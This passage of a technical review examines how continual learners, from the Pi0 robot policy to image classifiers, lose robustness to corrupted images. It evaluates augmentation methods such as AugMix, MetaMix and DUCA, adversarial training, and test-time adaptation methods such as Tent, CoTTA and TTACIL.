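| Goal | 0.72 | −0.017 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | −0.036 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Pi0 forgot almost nothing on the original scenes and improved slightly in three suites. But its success on earlier tasks in the altered scenes often fell to about zero after it learned only one or two more.

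Pi0's measured forgetting (NBT) is lowest on LIBERO-10 only because its initial success rate there was so low. A model that lost each task completely as soon as it started the next would have an NBT of about nine tenths of its initial success rate. For Pi0, that would be 0.42 on Goal and 0.16 on LIBERO-10, exactly what Ruiz and colleagues measured. On Spatial and Object, Pi0 lost about five sixths of what it could have lost.

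Replay seems to have barely reduced forgetting on the altered scenes. Liu, Kim and colleagues trained Pi0 on the Object suite without replay, and its NBT on the original scenes was 0.70, with an initial success rate of 0.91. Ruiz and colleagues trained their model with replay, and its NBT on the altered scenes was 0.48, with an initial success rate of 0.64. In both cases, NBT was about three quarters of the initial success rate. The two teams trained their models separately, so the close match may be partly coincidence.

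Ruiz and colleagues did not train a matched control on all ten tasks at once. The closest substitute is the Pi0 that Fei and colleagues tested, whose success rate of 0.79 under blur and fog shows that the model can succeed in such scenes. The comparison is loose because the two models differed before any forgetting. Ruiz and colleagues' newly trained Pi0 coped much better than Fei and colleagues' with camera changes and worse with reworded instructions.

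### Where the robustness went

The seven alterations have little in common, but on Spatial and Object, the combinations of task and training stage that still worked under one alteration mostly worked under the others, with average correlations of 0.73 and 0.82. If each alteration had its own cause of failure, the patterns should differ more, so Ruiz and colleagues suspect a common cause inside the model.

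To look for it, they compared the model's features for a task just after learning with its features for the same frames at the end. Their measure was linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). For two tables of features $X$ and $Y$, with one row per frame and each column centred on zero, it is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the frames have the same arrangement relative to one another, and lower values mean more drift.

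On the original scenes, the features drifted little anywhere in the model. On the altered scenes, the vision encoder, which processes the camera images first, was almost as stable. Its CKA was within 0.02 of the value for original scenes, even though training could change all its weights. The layers that combine images with the instruction consistently drifted slightly more on altered scenes than on original ones. The layers that produce the arm's movements drifted most, and the amount varied widely between tasks.

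The size of these differences is uncertain because the original and altered frames came from recordings of the model at different stages of training. The measurements in the movement layers also include the random noise that the model starts from when it plans a movement.

Ruiz and colleagues then used linear probes, which are simple regressions on a model's features, to predict the positions of the robot's gripper and of the object it was handling. They trained some probes on original scenes and tested them on both original and altered ones, and trained others on altered scenes. Of these three setups, training on original scenes and testing on altered ones gave the worst results in 96.6% of cases for the gripper and 92.9% for the object. Probes trained on altered scenes usually did not do as well as those trained and tested on original scenes.

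The features therefore still encoded the positions, but in a form that a readout trained on original scenes could not use. Ruiz and colleagues call this misalignment. The object's position is a more informative test than the arm's, because Pi0 receives the state of its own arm as an input.

It is less clear that misalignment caused the forgetting. A suite has 55 combinations of a training stage and a task learned by then, and in ten of them the task has just been learned. The transferred gripper probe was the worst in so many of the 55 combinations that it must have been the worst in most of those ten. The misalignment was therefore already present when Pi0 still succeeded on about half the altered scenes. It would have to grow to explain the later collapse, and a ranking of probes cannot show whether it did. Ruiz and colleagues describe their analysis of the features as correlational.

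### From robot arms to image classifiers

Only sensor noise matches the definition of a corruption used for image classifiers. It consists of fog and four kinds of blur (motion, Gaussian, zoom and glass), each at five strengths, but despite its name includes no noise in the narrow sense. Ruiz and colleagues plot success under sensor noise, which declines over the sequence, but they do not report its forgetting separately. On Goal, average forgetting was so close to the maximum that success must have fallen almost to zero under every alteration. Under blur and fog, it almost certainly fell from 0.64 on a new task to near zero.

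A robot's success rate probably exaggerates the damage compared with a classifier's accuracy, because a robot makes many decisions per attempt and a classifier makes only one per image. Pi0 plans new movements every five steps, so an attempt of 220 steps on the Spatial suite involves up to 44 decisions. If all 44 had to be right and errors were independent, a model that was right 99% of the time would succeed in 64% of attempts, and one that was right 95% of the time would succeed in only 10%. A robot can recover from some mistakes, but a small loss of accuracy could still greatly reduce its success rate.

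Pi0's instruction also specifies the task, as in task-incremental learning, so the experiment does not test how old and new classes compete. The vision encoder, the closest counterpart to a classifier's feature extractor, hardly drifted, so a classifier with a similar encoder might lose less. Ruiz and colleagues tested only one model with one replay method and trained it once per suite. Some combinations of task and alteration had as few as four test scenes.

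Still, the experiment shows that a model can keep nearly all its success on the images it rehearses while losing most of it on altered versions of the same tasks. How often and how severely this happens in image classification remains an open question.

### Evidence from image classification

Several studies test classifiers on corrupted images after each stage, but they average over all the classes learned so far, which does not separate old tasks from newly learned ones. *PASS++* reports such averages for CIFAR-100-C, using all 15 corruptions at the mildest severity. In those tests, DER's accuracy averaged 66.73% over the stages on clean images and 47.79% under Gaussian noise. Liu and colleagues' tests of BrainCL and Kundargi and colleagues' tests of SACK also combine old and new tasks.

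In *Out-of-distribution forgetting*, Guo, Chen and Yu (2023) tracked accuracy on the second class as networks learned CIFAR-10 one class at a time. They added a small bright square to the corner of many of that class's training images but left the test images unmarked. The table shows by how many points this mismatch lowered accuracy on the class, compared with training on unmarked images.

| Method | Cost when learned | Cost at the end |
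|---|---|---|
| AOP | 6.9 | 32.4 |
| OWM | 3.1 | 18.9 |
| iCaRL | 2.8 | 13.8 |
| GDumb | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| ER | 0.3 | 8.0 |
| DER++ | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| CN-DPM | 1.8 | −1.2 |

The mismatch did little harm at first but much more after the networks had learned later classes, even though the images of those classes were unmarked. The increase is clearest for AOP and OWM, which restrict changes to the weights, and for iCaRL. For ER and DER++, the differences are not much larger than the variation between runs. CN-DPM, which gives different tasks different parts of the network, did not show the increase. When networks learned all the classes together, the square made almost no difference.

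This supports the idea that a difference between training and test images can become more harmful as learning continues. However, the set-up reverses a corruption test, because the training images were altered and the test images were clean. The square also appeared in only one class, so a network could use it as a shortcut for recognising that class, whereas fog in a test set offers no such shortcut. The results for GDumb suggest another explanation for part of the increase. GDumb trains a new network from scratch on its buffer, so it has no old weights to overwrite. The harm probably grew in its case because it had more classes to tell apart and fewer stored images of each.

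*Robustness-preserving Lifelong Learning via Dataset Condensation* (2023) reports separate accuracies for old tasks and the current one on clean and attacked images. The same breakdown for corrupted images would show whether old tasks lose robustness faster than clean accuracy.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A suitable test could use experience replay on the task-incremental version of Split-CIFAR-100, where the network always chooses among ten classes. Training would need augmentation strong enough that the network's accuracy on corrupted images from each new task is well above chance.

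Two versions of the network would train on new images with this augmentation. One would replay the stored images unaltered, and the other would augment them in the same way. Both should be about equally robust on each new task. After every stage, the researchers would test both versions on every task learned so far, using clean images and the 15 standard corruptions at all five severities, with several random seeds. They would also test a control trained on all the tasks jointly.

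If both versions kept the same clean accuracy on old tasks but the one that replayed unaltered images lost more accuracy on corrupted images, the likely cause would be rehearsing only clean images. If neither lost more accuracy on corrupted images than on clean ones, retaining a task would also retain its robustness, at least in this setting. If both lost accuracy much faster on corrupted images than on clean ones, the cause would lie elsewhere, perhaps in normalisation statistics that no longer fit the old tasks. Recalculating those statistics for each old task before testing would show whether they were responsible.

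## Training for robustness during the task sequence

The usual way to make a classifier robust to corruptions is augmentation, which means training it on altered copies of its images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on ordinary image classifiers, calls augmentation a dominant direction of research that consistently improves robustness. A continual learner can augment both its new images and those in its replay buffer. The main tests of this idea use AugMix, or a version of it that adapts to the task sequence.

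### AugMix

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) is designed to produce training images that vary widely but still show the same object. It makes several altered versions of each image with short chains of operations and averages them, because a long chain adds variety but soon makes the picture unrecognisable.

For each training image $x$, the procedure is:

1. Build three chains, each with one to three operations picked at random. The nine operations are rotating, shearing and shifting (the last two horizontally or vertically), posterising, solarising (inverting the brightest pixels), and two that spread out the range of brightness, autocontrast and equalise.
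2. Draw three weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ from a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) distribution, which makes every set of three positive numbers with a sum of 1 equally likely.
3. Draw a number $m$ from a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and blend the result with the original:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x).$$

For example, a pixel might have a brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255. The first chain rotates the image, which moves a pixel of 180 into that position. The second posterises the image and lowers the original pixel to 96. The third shifts a pixel of 215 into that position and solarises it to 255 − 215 = 40. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average is 90 + 28.8 + 8 = 126.8. If $m$ is 0.6, the final value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 126.8, or about 111.

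AugMix makes two such copies of every image and trains the network to give similar answers for all three versions. If $p$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predicted class probabilities for the original and the copies, $M$ is their average and $y$ is the correct label, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}, \qquad \text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\text{KL}(p\,\|\,M) + \text{KL}(p_1\,\|\,M) + \text{KL}(p_2\,\|\,M)\big],$$

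where $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,M) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/M_k)$. The second term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the three predictions agree. If a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the original and one copy but 0.6 for the other copy, the divergence is about 0.06.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts separately on a Wide ResNet that learned all its classes at once. The table gives accuracy on corrupted images.

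| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.1 | 46.7 |
| One random chain per image | 83.0 | 56.4 |
| One random chain, with the consistency loss | 85.3 | 59.2 |
| Mixed chains | 86.9 | 60.2 |
| Mixed chains, with the consistency loss (AugMix) | 88.8 | 64.1 |

The random operations alone added about 10 points on both datasets. Mixing and the consistency loss added smaller amounts. AugMix had almost no effect on clean accuracy, which averaged 94.6% with standard training and 94.9% with AugMix across four architectures on CIFAR-10.

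### How MetaMix adapts the mixture

AugMix draws its weights from the same distributions throughout training. Wang and colleagues argue that this does not suit a task sequence, because the best mixture may differ from task to task and a network that repeatedly replays a small buffer may memorise the alterations. Their method, MetaMix, keeps the nine operations and the consistency loss but uses a small LSTM to set $w$ and $m$. An LSTM is a network that carries an internal state from one step to the next, so its output can depend on earlier tasks.

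At each training step, the LSTM receives:

- the dot product of the loss gradients for a batch of buffer images and a batch of new ones, which is negative when learning the new images would harm the old ones;
- the loss on the buffer images, which rises as the network forgets;
- the classifier's features for both batches.

The LSTM has only five hidden units and about 20,000 parameters, compared with more than 11 million in the ResNet-18 that it assists.

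The LSTM cannot train on the test corruptions, so MetaMix imitates the test with the operations it has. At every step, it shuffles the nine operations and labels five to seven of them pseudo-seen ($S$) and the others pseudo-unseen ($U$). It then updates the classifier's weights $\theta$ on images altered with $S$, and the LSTM's weights $\phi$ on images altered with $U$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \gamma\,\nabla_\theta\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\text{JS}_S(\theta, \phi)\big],$$
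$$\phi' = \phi - \beta\,\nabla_\phi\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta') + \lambda\,\text{JS}_U(\theta', \phi)\big].$$

The LSTM's update runs three times per step. The aim is to find mixtures for which practice on some operations carries over to others.

This two-level optimisation may not work quite as intended. Wang and colleagues solve it with a first-order method, which normally ignores the effect of $\phi$ on $\theta'$. In that case, the LSTM can reduce its loss only by changing the pseudo-unseen images, most easily by pushing $m$ towards 1 so that the copies barely differ from the original. MetaMix's good results suggest that the LSTM does not push $m$ that close to 1, but checking the learned values of $m$ would settle the question.

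### How much the adaptation adds

Wang and colleagues combined each augmentation with DER++ and a buffer of 500 images. The table shows accuracy on corrupted images at the end of the task sequence. It includes RandAugment for comparison, which applies the same nine operations without the consistency loss.

| Test | RandAugment | AugMix | MetaMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental Split-CIFAR-10-C | 54.4 | 89.8 | 91.0 |
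| Task-incremental Split-CIFAR-100-C | 26.8 | 64.0 | 66.4 |
| Task-incremental Split-miniImageNet-C | 18.5 | 52.7 | 55.3 |
| Class-incremental Split-CIFAR-10-C | 11.2 | 63.4 | 64.0 |
| Class-incremental Split-CIFAR-100-C | 6.0 | 23.0 | 26.1 |
| Class-incremental Split-miniImageNet-C | 2.9 | 16.9 | 19.0 |

MetaMix outperformed AugMix by 2.4 points on Split-CIFAR-100-C when the network was given the task identity and by 3.1 points when it was not. Results varied by less than a point between runs, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The lead was much smaller on class-incremental Split-CIFAR-10-C, where AugMix was more accurate on five of the 15 corruption types.

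MetaMix's lead over AugMix comes mainly from higher accuracy on newly learned tasks rather than better retention. According to the supplement to *MetaMix*, both methods lost an average of 19.7 points of corrupted accuracy on earlier tasks in the task-incremental version of Split-CIFAR-100-C. Adding those losses back gives an average accuracy on newly learned tasks of about 82% with AugMix and 84% with MetaMix, which accounts for the whole lead. In the class-incremental version, MetaMix forgot slightly less, losing 60.0 points compared with 61.1 for AugMix.

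The ablations, in which Wang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method, also raise doubts about how much adapting to the sequence matters.

| Version, on Split-CIFAR-100-C | Task-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 64.0 | 23.0 |
| Learned weights, all operations treated alike | 65.5 | 24.4 |
| MetaMix with an ordinary small network in place of the LSTM | 66.3 | 25.8 |
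| MetaMix | 66.4 | 26.1 |

Learning the weights and splitting the operations each add between 0.9 and 1.6 points. The LSTM's memory of earlier tasks adds only 0.2, less than the variation between runs. An ordinary network can still respond to the current images, but Wang and colleagues' tests don't rule out the simpler explanation that one good set of weights, fixed for the whole sequence, might do just as well.

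Other changes to the training affect accuracy more than switching from AugMix to MetaMix. In the task-incremental test, MetaMix's accuracy fell from 66.4% to 60.6% when it used only images from the buffer. Enlarging the buffer from 500 to 3,000 images raised AugMix's accuracy from 64.0% to 74.1%, about four times the gain from switching to MetaMix.

MetaMix also takes nearly twice as long to train, at 179 seconds per pass over the data compared with 91 for AugMix. A fair comparison would give AugMix the same computing time, for example by training it for more passes, although extra passes could increase forgetting.

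Most of the benefit therefore comes from AugMix. It supplies 53 of the 56 points gained over DER++ without augmentation on task-incremental Split-CIFAR-100-C, but that baseline's near-chance accuracy is in doubt. Ordinary training provides a safer comparison. There, AugMix added 17 points for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100-C, and if it added only that much here, it would still account for almost nine tenths of the combined gain.

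The supplement also compares MetaMix on known and unknown corruptions of CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 93.5% on known and 91.0% on unknown corruptions in the task-incremental test, and 69.8% and 64.0% in the class-incremental test. The known corruptions are presumably the nine training operations. A small rotation may be easier to handle than heavy noise regardless of training, so the gaps of 2.5 and 5.8 points may not be due to unfamiliarity alone.

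### DUCA and edge images

Gowda and colleagues designed DUCA to make a network rely less on texture. It adds a second view of each training image that shows little except outlines, whereas AugMix varies the images at random. A Sobel filter produces this view. Around each pixel, it measures how sharply brightness changes from left to right ($G_x$) and from top to bottom ($G_y$), then computes the edge strength $\sqrt{G_x^2 + G_y^2}$. In the resulting view, clear sky is black and the outline of an aeroplane is bright.

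DUCA trains one ResNet-18, the working network, on ordinary images and another on edge images. A third, the memory network, follows the working network slowly and makes the predictions when the system is in use. On top of its ordinary classification loss, the working network has two terms that align it with the others:

$$\lambda\big(\lVert f_{\text{edge}}(x_{\text{edge}}) - f_{\text{work}}(x)\rVert^2 + \lVert f_{\text{mem}}(x_b) - f_{\text{work}}(x_b)\rVert^2\big).$$

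The first term applies to new and stored images, and the second applies only to stored images $x_b$. The edge network has matching terms, so the two trained networks learn from each other, and the memory network constrains both.

The memory network's weights are a running average. At randomly chosen steps, they change to

$$\theta_{\text{mem}} \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{mem}} + 0.001\,\theta_{\text{work}}.$$

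If the memory network's average is updated on one step in ten, the old weights still make up half of it after about 6,900 steps. A Split-CIFAR-10 task lasts about 15,600 steps with batches of 32 images and 50 passes over the data, so the memory network takes a large part of a task to catch up.

Extra computation alone probably does not explain DUCA's lead over ER, DER++ and CLS-ER on corrupted images, because CLS-ER also uses three networks during training. However, all four methods used only random cropping and mirroring as data augmentation, so the experiment does not show whether an edge network provides any benefit that AugMix would not.

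The edge images help only when the network uses them correctly. Adding them to the ordinary augmentations lowered clean accuracy for both ER and DER++ on class-incremental Split-CIFAR-100 (see table).

| Method | 200 stored images | 500 stored images |
|---|---|---|
| ER | 21.40 | 28.02 |
| ER, edges as augmentation | 19.47 | 23.96 |
| DER++ | 29.60 | 41.40 |
| DER++, edges as augmentation | 24.40 | 34.30 |
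| DUCA without the edge network, edges as augmentation | 42.01 | 49.55 |
| DUCA | 45.38 | 54.27 |

A single network may struggle to fit both photographs and their edge images because the two look very different. On DN4IL, where each task has a different artistic style, the same augmentation raised ER's accuracy by 0.9 points with the smaller buffer and 2.4 with the larger one. The separate edge network raised DUCA's accuracy on DN4IL from 39.76% to 44.23%, also a larger gain than on Split-CIFAR-10.

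No one has tested whether DUCA's robustness to corruptions comes from its use of outlines. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) trains some networks on plain edge images and others on edge images painted in the styles of artworks, which separates the effect of shape from the effect of varied styles. Testing DUCA on corrupted images with each kind of edge image, and with no edge network, would help separate these effects in a continual learner.

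### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the version, within a small distance $\varepsilon$, that the network finds hardest:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial training did not help in Wang and colleagues' tests. On task-incremental Split-CIFAR-100-C, DER++ scored 10.2% with it and 10.6% without it. They suggest that adversarial images look too much like the originals to prepare a network for real corruptions.

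Results from training on a single task count against this explanation. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different limits on how far each pixel could change. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 1/255 raised accuracy on corrupted images from 74.5% to 82.7%. The usual limit of 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly worse than no adversarial training, because the larger changes also reduce accuracy on clean images. Limiting the total size of the change instead gave 83.4%, even though typical corruptions change an image about ten times as much as that limit allows.

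Kireev and colleagues chose these limits using the test corruptions, which could have inflated the gains, but choosing them using separate validation corruptions gave the same results.

Wang and colleagues do not state the limit they used. A limit of 8/255 could explain why adversarial training brought no improvement, but not why accuracy was close to chance, since Kireev and colleagues' network stayed far above chance with that limit.

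In a task sequence, adversarial training also speeds up forgetting. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* reports that, on class-incremental Split-CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, adversarial training reduced DER++'s clean accuracy from 65.6% to 45.4% and raised average forgetting from 32 to 47 points. The paper traces the added forgetting to the gradients. An attack on a new image raises the network's probability for wrong classes, often ones from earlier tasks. If the probability of "bird" for a picture of a truck rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the training step pushes the "bird" score down four times as hard. Attacking only the stored images reduced forgetting.

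Adversarial training also helps more with images from some cameras than from others. Kireev and colleagues found that accuracy fell under fog and low contrast, even with well-chosen perturbation limits. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) likewise reports the largest losses for those two corruptions among networks trained on ImageNet. On larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, Kireev and colleagues' best setting raised overall accuracy by less than a percentage point.

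Adversarial training may still be useful as an addition to AugMix. Kireev and colleagues developed a variant that disturbs the network's internal features instead of the pixels, and adding it to AugMix raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 59.3% to 61.1% on corrupted ImageNet photographs. In continual learning, this gain would have to outweigh the accuracy lost because adversarial training speeds up forgetting. Recent adversarially robust continual learners limit that forgetting by adjusting the scores of old classes and choosing which images to store, but the tests reported in the supplementary materials for one such method cover attacks but not noise, blur or fog.

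### Augmentations that resemble the test corruptions

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) raises an objection that applies to both AugMix and MetaMix. Neither method trains on the test corruptions, but their operations can produce similar images. Solarising creates bright pixels, as impulse noise does, and the average of several shifted copies of an image looks much like motion blur. A network may therefore do well on the benchmark because it was trained on images similar to those in the test.

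Mintun and colleagues described each corruption and augmentation by the average change it causes in a trained network's features. They then measured the distance from each corruption to the most similar of 100,000 sampled augmentations. They used the closest sample because a network can learn from examples it rarely sees. After training with all 512 subsets of AugMix's nine operations, they found that a smaller distance usually went with a lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types.

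They also built a new benchmark from the 10 of 30 candidate corruptions that differed most from the standard ones. They set the severities so that an ordinary network performed about equally well on both benchmarks.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.0 | 72.9 |
| AugMix | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| Gain | 15.9 | 11.1 |

About 30% of AugMix's gain disappeared on the dissimilar corruptions. On ImageNet, the gain fell from 8.9 points to 5.3, a loss of about 40%. The gain also varied widely between corruptions. On the new ImageNet benchmark, AugMix raised accuracy by 25 points for one type of noise but by only 0.3 points for a corruption called inverse sparkles. The objection is therefore partly right, because resemblance inflates AugMix's scores, but most of the average improvement remains without it.

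MetaMix's pseudo-unseen operations come from the same nine operations as its pseudo-seen ones, so they do not solve the problem. Learning to generalise from rotation to solarising may not help with fog. However, MetaMix's lead over AugMix does not seem to depend on how closely the test corruptions resemble the training operations. On task-incremental Split-CIFAR-100-C, the lead was smallest under impulse noise, at 1.3 points, and largest under fog, at 2.9. Testing both methods on Mintun and colleagues' dissimilar corruptions after each task would show how much of their robustness extends to corruptions outside the standard benchmark.

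Newer augmentations also need to be tested on corruptions that don't resemble them. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C by training ordinary classifiers with computer-generated images and artistic styles. Mintun and colleagues found that an earlier method based on artistic styles also lost much of its advantage on dissimilar corruptions. Generated images can also be a problem in continual learning, because a generator that has learned from every class can supply new pictures of old classes, which in effect gives the learner access to earlier data.

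## Adapting the model to corrupted images while it is in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model on unlabelled test images while the model is in use. It can use the corrupted images themselves, whereas augmentation has to prepare the model in advance for corruptions that nobody can fully list.

### Two meanings of "continual"

Continual test-time adaptation sounds like continual learning but is a different problem. The classes stay fixed, no labels arrive, and the images change over time, perhaps from fog to snow to noise. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* compares the two along these lines:

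| | Continual learning | Continual test-time adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Usually the classes | The look of the images |
| Labels | Supplied for each task | None |
| Earlier data | Often a replay buffer | Original training data unavailable |
| Passes over the data | Often many | One |
| What the model can forget | Earlier tasks | Abilities it had before deployment |

A network that adapts well to 15 corruptions in a row still has no way to learn an eleventh class on CIFAR-10.

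### Adapting without labels

The simplest method is the one that Schneider and colleagues tried on ResNet-50, recalculating the normalisation statistics on the corrupted images. With $n$ test images, the new mean is a weighted average of the training mean and the test mean:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{N_0}{N_0+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N_0+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}.$$

The variance follows the same rule. The training statistics count as much as $N_0$ test images, so with $N_0 = 16$ and eight test images, the training mean gets two thirds of the weight in the new mean.

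Tent, a method from 2021, also changes some learned parameters. It lowers the entropy of the network's predictions,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which makes them more confident. A two-class prediction of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.33. For each batch, Tent takes a gradient step on the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ that each batch normalisation layer applies after rescaling:

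$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \alpha\,\nabla_\gamma H, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \alpha\,\nabla_\beta H.$$

These make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

CoTTA (2022) uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Each update combines 0.999 of the teacher's weights with 0.001 of the student's, the same proportions as in DUCA's memory network. When confidence is low, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of the image. It also resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step.

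The survey collects results for these methods on the 15 standard corruptions at severity 5, applied one after another without resetting the model between them. The table shows accuracy, calculated from the survey's error rates. RMT is a later method that uses a teacher model and a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5 | 53.5 | 18.0 |
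| New normalisation statistics | 79.6 | 64.2 | 34.8 |
| Tent | 79.3 | 65.8 | 37.5 |
| CoTTA | 83.8 | 69.5 | 43.8 |
| RMT | 86.1 | 70.6 | 45.2 |

New statistics alone account for 23 of the 30 points that RMT gains on CIFAR-10-C, and 17 of the 27 on ImageNet-C. The test conditions are favourable, however. According to the survey, the usual CIFAR tests use large batches of 200 images with a good mix of classes, and the corruptions always come in the same order.

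### TTACIL

Marouf and colleagues bring test-time adaptation into class-incremental learning with TTACIL, the system behind their noise tests. It starts from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and works as follows:

1. On the first task, train small adapters and leave the pretrained weights frozen. After that task, the adapters stay fixed too.
2. For each class $k$ in each task, store a prototype, the average of the features $E(x)$ over its $N_k$ training images:
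$$c_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{j:\,y_j = k} E(x_j).$$
3. Classify an image by comparing its features $z = E(x)$ with every prototype:
$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z \cdot c_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z \cdot c_j)}.$$
4. For each batch of 16 test images, make $M = 8$ randomly altered copies $\tilde{x}_m$ of every image and average the predictions:
$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid \tilde{x}_m).$$
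5. Take one gradient step to lower the entropy of $\bar{p}$, changing only the scales and shifts in the layer normalisation layers. Classify the batch, then restore the old values.

Averaging the predictions before computing the entropy means that the entropy is low only when the predictions are confident and agree. If one copy of a photograph gets 0.9 for "cat" and another gets 0.9 for "dog", each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, but their average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69. The step lowers this entropy by making the two predictions more similar.

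The reset means that adaptation cannot cause forgetting from one batch to the next.

ADAM ("adapt and merge", unrelated to the optimiser of that name) also trains adapters on the first task but does not adapt at test time, so comparing it with TTACIL shows the effect of the entropy step. Accuracies are averages over all training stages, and the noise is Gaussian, shot and impulse at severity 5.

| Method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, noise | VTAB, noise | OmniBenchmark, noise |
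|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen prototypes | 86.3 | 40.5 | 66.7 | 77.0 |
| ADAM | 90.9 | 50.4 | 68.1 | 78.9 |
| TTACIL | 91.9 | 55.6 | 68.4 | 79.3 |

On noisy CIFAR-100, TTACIL is 15 points more accurate than the frozen prototypes, but 10 of those points come from the first-task adapters. On the other two datasets, the entropy step adds less than half a point. Noise still lowers TTACIL's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 36 points, compared with 40 for ADAM.

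Much of TTACIL's lead over ADAM on noisy CIFAR-100 comes from Gaussian noise, where it scored 47.3% to ADAM's 37.5%. Under shot and impulse noise, the lead was just under 3 points. In the supplement's test of 11 corruption types, TTACIL was behind ADAM on zoom blur, snow, frost and fog. Its average lead across the ten types other than Gaussian noise is only 0.6 points. For an outdoor camera whose main problem is the weather, these results give little reason to choose TTACIL over ADAM.

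Marouf and colleagues also varied parts of the method on clean images from VTAB and ImageNet-R.

| Parameters adapted at test time | VTAB | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 73.6 |
| All 87 million | 43.3 | 26.0 |
| Adapters, 1.2 million | 89.9 | 75.3 |
| Layer normalisation, 0.04 million | 90.5 | 75.2 |

Adapting every weight severely reduced accuracy, even with a single step. The paper's text gives slightly lower accuracies for this case than its table, but both support the same conclusion. Taking four steps instead of one also lowered accuracy, from 90.6% to 80.8% on VTAB and from 75.1% to 69.1% on ImageNet-R. Using more than four altered copies made almost no difference.

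Adapting the model while it is in use makes TTACIL much slower than ADAM. On an A100, a data-centre processor, TTACIL took 1,820 milliseconds to process a batch of 16 images, about 67 times as long as ADAM, which took 27.

### How adaptation without a reset fails

Most other methods carry their changes over from one batch to the next, so mistakes can build up. The gradient of the entropy with respect to a class's score $o_k$ shows why:

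$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial o_k} = -p_k\,(\log p_k + H).$$

For the class with the highest probability, this is negative unless all classes are tied, so a step that lowers the entropy raises that class's score whether or not the class is correct. If a network gives an image of a dog in fog a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", the step raises the score for "cat", and the next foggy dog is more likely to get the same wrong label. The helpful steps can outweigh the harmful ones when most predictions are right, but under severe corruption most predictions may be wrong.

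Low entropy also does not guarantee that a network is useful. A network that labels every image "cat" with complete certainty has zero entropy, the lowest possible value. Networks that adapt for a long time do drift towards predicting only a few classes. Press and colleagues, whose benchmark is described below, define collapse more broadly, to include any adapting model that becomes less accurate than the same model without adaptation.

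A slowly averaged teacher delays the problem but does not remove it, according to Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*. They write the teacher's weights after $n$ steps as

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n = \beta^n\,\theta_0 + (1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{\,n-i}\,\theta^{\text{student}}_i.$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of its old weights that the teacher keeps at each step. With the usual value of 0.999, the original weights $\theta_0$ make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their mistakes, and its predictions are the targets used to train the next student.

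The same drift can make the model worse at what it could do before deployment, including classifying the original, uncorrupted images. Sójka and colleagues measured a related quantity, the negative flip rate, which is the share of test images that the original network classified correctly but the adapted one gets wrong. It rose over time in most of their experiments with averaged teachers. Their test images were corrupted or in unfamiliar styles, so the rate does not show how much accuracy a network loses on clean photographs.

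### Continuously Changing Corruptions

Short tests can miss a collapse, so Press, Schneider and colleagues built a much longer test, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million images per run. It first appeared in a 2022 abstract, *CCC*, and then in *RDumb* (2023).

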